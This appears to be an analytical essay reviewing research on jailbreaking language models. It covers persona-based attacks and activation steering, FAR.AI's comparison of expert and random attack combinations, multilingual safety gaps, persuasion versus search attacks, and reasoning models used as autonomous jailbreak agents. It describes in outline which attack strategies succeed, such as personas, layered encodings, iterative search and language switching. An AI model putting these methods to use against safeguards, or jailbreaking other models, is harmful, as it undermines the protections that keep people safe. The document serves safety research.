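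The researchers then used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply. These produced harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful answers. The models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. The axis therefore seems to differ from the refusal direction.

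Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention that acts only when the model has moved too far from its usual character:

ψ ← ψ + v · max(τ − ψ·v, 0)

Here ψ is again the activations, v is the assistant axis, and τ is a minimum value. The rule raises the activations to τ along the axis if they are below it, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Applying it to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on ability tests. This is good evidence that the change of character helps cause the harmful answers, though many remained.

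The kind of character a model plays matters, as well as the character's distance from the assistant. In another test, a model answered an unrelated question in some role and then received a harmful request. The model's position on the axis during the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the request, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

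The axis is also relevant to slow jailbreaks like John V's. In simulated conversations, models drifted away from the assistant persona when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. But a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, not its earlier position. A slow conversation may therefore work more by leading to messages that would seem odd as an opening than by building momentum. This is only a suggestion, because the simulations lasted at most 15 turns and weren't attacks.

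The assistant's character comes only partly from safety training. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models along the same axis, their self-descriptions more often fit therapists and consultants. Post-training seems to select and develop a character from material the model already has, and to tie the model to that character only loosely.

### Guards, distractions and arguments

Changing the model's character thus corresponds to a real change inside the network, but that change explains role-play attacks, not jailbreaks in general. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tried, including one that worked on 75 percent of the same requests to GPT-4. It even refused a harmless request presented in the same way, so it was probably reacting to the role-play itself. But for every harmful request, at least one of the other attacks succeeded against Claude.

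The idea that a jailbreak fools a guard is partly accurate. Disguising a request as code can suppress the model's internal harm signal, much as a guard might fail to recognize a smuggled object. But in a downloaded model with no added safeguards, the network that misses the harm also writes the answer. The signal can return during writing, so the model can detect harm it first missed, while a guard at a gate gets only one look.

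The evidence for distraction is weaker. Surrounding a harmful request with unrelated ones worked for nearly half the requests on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and it caused some of the largest drops in the signal that Ball and colleagues measured. But they measured that signal at the end of the prompt, where the harmless text may have weakened it. The model also answered the harmful request, so it can't have ignored it. Distraction better explains why some jailbroken answers are worse than the model's usual ones.

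In most of the successful persuasive jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested on Qwen2, the model still showed internal signs that the request was harmful. Their detector, which is based on the harmfulness signal, classified 75 percent of these prompts as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safeguard classifier, caught only 17.8 percent. Attackers who get an answer by giving reasons for a request may therefore be wrong to believe that they convinced the model it was harmless.

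## Can experienced attackers tell which prompts will work?

An attacker can be wrong about why a prompt works and still be good at choosing prompts. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safety of AI systems, published what is probably the most direct test of that skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that an experienced red teamer put together with attacks that a computer put together at random.

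### One red teamer against a random draw

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, public code and online communities. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. The other 44 are additions, such as a persona, an appeal to authority, an encoding that disguises the text, or a follow-up message. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. A computer drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500 based on what tends to work in practice. Both sets used the 23 basic techniques about equally often, so the red teamer's judgment mainly affected the choice of additions.

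The team ran all 1,500 combinations on four closed models. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and computer attacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in any domain. To save money, the team first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and then on 24, and dropped it from a domain if it worked on fewer than half.

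| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the red teamer's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks by an order of magnitude for some models. The counts rose about 6-fold for Grok and 13-fold for Gemini. But the red teamer had only half as many combinations as the computer, so the share that worked rose about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. The true counts are probably higher for both the red teamer and the computer, because in a check against human labels, the automated graders missed 23.6 percent of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2.3 percent of failures as successes.

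The red teamer could evidently tell useful techniques from useless ones. Timm and colleagues estimated each technique's effect by comparing combinations in the random set that included it with those that didn't. The five techniques the red teamer most clearly favored all raised the success rate there. Five others the red teamer left out made almost no difference or lowered it. This is a fair check because the red teamer had no part in choosing the random combinations.

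Random selection is a weak baseline, though. The red teamer consistently included techniques with a track record, and someone with no opinions about language models could have done the same using a table of past results. The researchers didn't compare the red teamer's choices with ones made from such a table. The study by Yu and colleagues raises a similar doubt, since its self-described experts mostly imitated attacks that had already worked for other people.

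### The same weak points

Timm and colleagues also asked whether the red teamer had found different weaknesses from the random search. Two models with successful jailbreaks and five domains make ten pairs of model and domain. The researchers ranked these pairs by how often the random attacks succeeded, ranked them again by how often the red teamer's attacks succeeded, and compared the two orders with a rank correlation:

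ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, and n is 10. The result is 1 if the orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.93, so the squared differences added up to about 12, compared with 330 for a complete reversal. The red teamer did best where random attacks also did best.

Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but didn't uncover new kinds of vulnerability. That seems right for the domains, but the red teamer couldn't invent a new kind of attack, because both sets used the same 67 techniques. The correlation could also be high even if the two sets had succeeded through quite different techniques. For example, if a model's biology safeguards are stronger than its others against every kind of attack, biology will rank near the bottom in both sets.

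The test doesn't show how well the red teamer could judge a particular prompt. Of the 500 combinations, 115 didn't become universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and nobody asked the red teamer to predict which ones. The same 500 produced no universal jailbreaks on two of the models, so the choice of target mattered at least as much as the choice of prompt. Experience can also go out of date when a model is updated. Ten of the red teamer's combinations were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5.

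The researchers left out attacks that change in response to the model's replies. Much of a red teamer's skill may consist of reading a refusal and adjusting to it, which this test couldn't measure. Zero successes in 500 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

The results also favor neither folk theory. A successful combination might contain both an encoding, which fits the filter view, and a persona, which fits the built-in view, so its success would be consistent with either. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said on *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that many of the most effective techniques "aren't technical at all" and resemble social engineering of a gullible person. But his team picked its attacks well without settling how to picture a model. When the host offered him three options (a predictor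 of text, a simulator of characters or an agent with goals), he declined to choose one.

### Is safety thinner outside English?

A rule of thumb is easier to test than a general feel for what works. One common rule is that models are less safe in languages other than English, especially those with little training data. Mismatched generalization would explain this, and Ifebi and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B fit the rule well.

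In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 315 requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of 16 closed models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how randomly it picks its words. Each configuration answered each request ten times in every language, producing about 1.9 million replies.

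Unsafe replies were most common in English in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek ones and 2 of the 5 Claude ones. On average, Grok configurations gave unsafe replies 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali, Grok's safest language. GPT models often did follow the rule and were least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

Zhang and colleagues found signs that Grok hadn't understood the request in only 2.2 percent of its replies, too few to explain why it seemed safer in Bengali. Poor translations had little effect overall, but a few distorted the results for particular prompts, such as one in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car".

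The 22 configurations are weaker evidence than 22 separate models would be, because different settings of one model tend to behave alike. When the researchers repeated the test on another set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but they were not the same 22. Eight fewer Grok configurations showed the pattern, while eight GPT configurations now did. So even an attacker who knows a model's family can't be sure that switching languages will help.

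Nobody knows why some models are less safe in English. Mismatched generalization doesn't explain why a model would refuse more reliably in Bengali than in English. The rule still has some value for an attacker willing to retry, because replies in languages with less training data varied more from one attempt to the next.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict which replies would be safe. It estimates how robust each AI model is and how hard each request is to refuse in each language. They scored its predictions by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen safe reply as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The statistical model scored 0.834 on a family of AI models left out of the fitting. Looking up how other families had responded to the same request in the same language did slightly better, scoring 0.863.

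### Is it better to persuade or to search?

Another rule of thumb is that a good story works better than technical trickery. The Talos logs seem to support this, since most of the attackers in them just claimed to have permission.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested persuasion and other automated attacks on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. In the persuasion attack, an uncensored model reworded each request once, using strategies people use to persuade one another. In a search attack, it tried several versions of each request, kept the promising ones and revised them after seeing the replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply as harmful.

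| Model | Search, all requests | Search, answered only | Persuasion, all requests | Persuasion, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

The "answered only" columns leave out attempts that got an empty reply, which were 44 percent of attempts on Fable 5. An empty reply could come from the model or from a safeguard classifier, and the figures don't separate the two cases.

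Search worked better than persuasion on all three models. On the requests that Fable 5 answered, search succeeded 14 times as often as persuasion, but on Fable 5.1 the two attacks had nearly equal success rates. An attacker who had concluded from Fable 5 that persuasion wasn't worth trying would have ignored one of the best attacks on Fable 5.1.

That comparison is confounded because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and the newer attacker may have been more persuasive. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker. Persuasion worked over four times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, while search worked about equally well on the requests each model answered. The two models may still differ in their robustness to search, since the requests that Fable 5 answered may have been the milder ones.

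The successes against Fable 5 don't contradict FAR.AI's result. Franco counted every request that got a harmful answer, on subjects including misinformation and insults, while Timm and colleagues looked for a single fixed attack that worked on most requests about weapons or hacking.

Fixed templates, such as encodings and stock role-play scripts, did far worse than either attack. They succeeded in at most 0.17 percent of nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two models Franco tested them on. This is evidence against the advice to disguise a request, at least when the disguise is fixed and used alone. The red teamer in FAR.AI's test used encodings but combined them with other techniques.

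### Attackers without a theory

If a theory of where a model's safety lives helps an attacker choose prompts, attackers without one should do worse. One way to attack without a theory is repeated sampling, in which a program makes random changes to a refused prompt and keeps trying. If every attempt on every prompt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts will succeed on about 63 percent of the prompts. If instead half the prompts have a 2 percent chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average chance is still 1 percent, but 100 attempts will succeed on only about 43 percent of the prompts. Predicting the result of a long attack therefore requires knowing how much the chance of success varies between prompts.

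*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) estimated these differences for five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For two of them, Biroli used results from up to 100 random variations of each prompt to predict how many prompts would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 variations. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Biroli's formula assumes a theory of refusal, which it treats as a barrier of varying height, but the attack doesn't require knowing what a prompt means or why a model refuses it.

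Many of the replies counted as successes weren't harmful. When people checked replies from one model without seeing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with only 14 percent of the successes counted by the main automated judge and 79 percent of those counted by a stricter one. The predictions were about as accurate with the stricter judge. Random attempts may therefore be predictable in large numbers but much less useful to an attacker than the raw counts suggest.

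AI models can also plan attacks themselves. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models try to talk nine other models into answering 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations. They report an overall success rate of 97.14 percent, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests got the highest harm score in at least one pairing of attacker and target. Success rates for individual targets ranged from 2.86 percent of requests for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

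These attackers' instructions suggested persuasive strategies, and Hagendorff and colleagues found that the attackers mostly used those and showed little creativity of their own. The attackers had presumably also learned about persuasion from human writing. So the experiment shows that a machine can apply people's rules of thumb, but not whether an attacker does better with those rules than without them.

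Direct contests between people and programs don't settle this either. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained by having it compete against other models. The attacking model had a higher average success rate than human red teamers on one set of indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the target model reads. According to a footnote, people may still find kinds of attack that the attacking model wouldn't.

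*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compares an automated search with a human red-teaming challenge on 29 shared scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, but usually a few hundred people tried each one, while the search had a single run. Success by someone in such a large group is poor evidence that any particular person knew what would work.

An attacker's general ability may matter more than their theory of how refusal works. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell as the target's ability overtook the attacker's. If people follow the same pattern, human red teamers will become less effective as models improve, whatever they believe about where safety lives.

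### Accurate intuition and correct explanations

Pliny, who called jailbreaking "99% intuition", could reply that a person can know what will work without being able to explain it. FAR.AI's test supports this. Red teamers also see quickly whether a prompt has worked, which should help them develop accurate intuitions.

Machines can also make such predictions without explaining them. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, trained a small model to predict which prompts would do better against a larger one, and it ranked them correctly 91.1 percent of the time by one measure of success. They studied only one type of attack, but if a small model can learn to rank prompts from examples, a person who has tried thousands could plausibly learn to as well.

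But accurate choices don't show that a red teamer's explanation for them is right, just as a successful edit to a model's weights doesn't prove the theory behind the edit. An explanation needs to predict something that past results don't already suggest, such as which language will be weakest on a new model, or whether persuasion will work better on the next version. The rules of thumb about language and persuasion did poorly at this. Some models were least safe in English, and persuasion worked less well than search on all three Anthropic models, by a wide margin on Fable 5 and a narrow one on its successor.

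Measuring red teamers' intuition would require recording their predictions before each attack, which no published study appears to have done. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), red teamers had up to 30 minutes for each attempt and only afterwards rated it as failed, partially successful or fully successful.

FAR.AI's test comes closest to answering this question. On The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave said that the team asked its expert which methods were most likely to succeed and then used those more often. The expert was forecasting how well techniques work in general, and the published results include no probabilities or separate forecasts for each model.

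Such forecasts would be easy to score. One standard method averages the squared error (f − o)², where f is the predicted probability of success and o is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A red teamer who had given each of the 500 combinations a 70 percent chance of being a universal jailbreak would have scored 0.18 on Grok 4.5 but 0.49 on Fable 5. A fair test would therefore need several models, including some the red teamer had never attacked.
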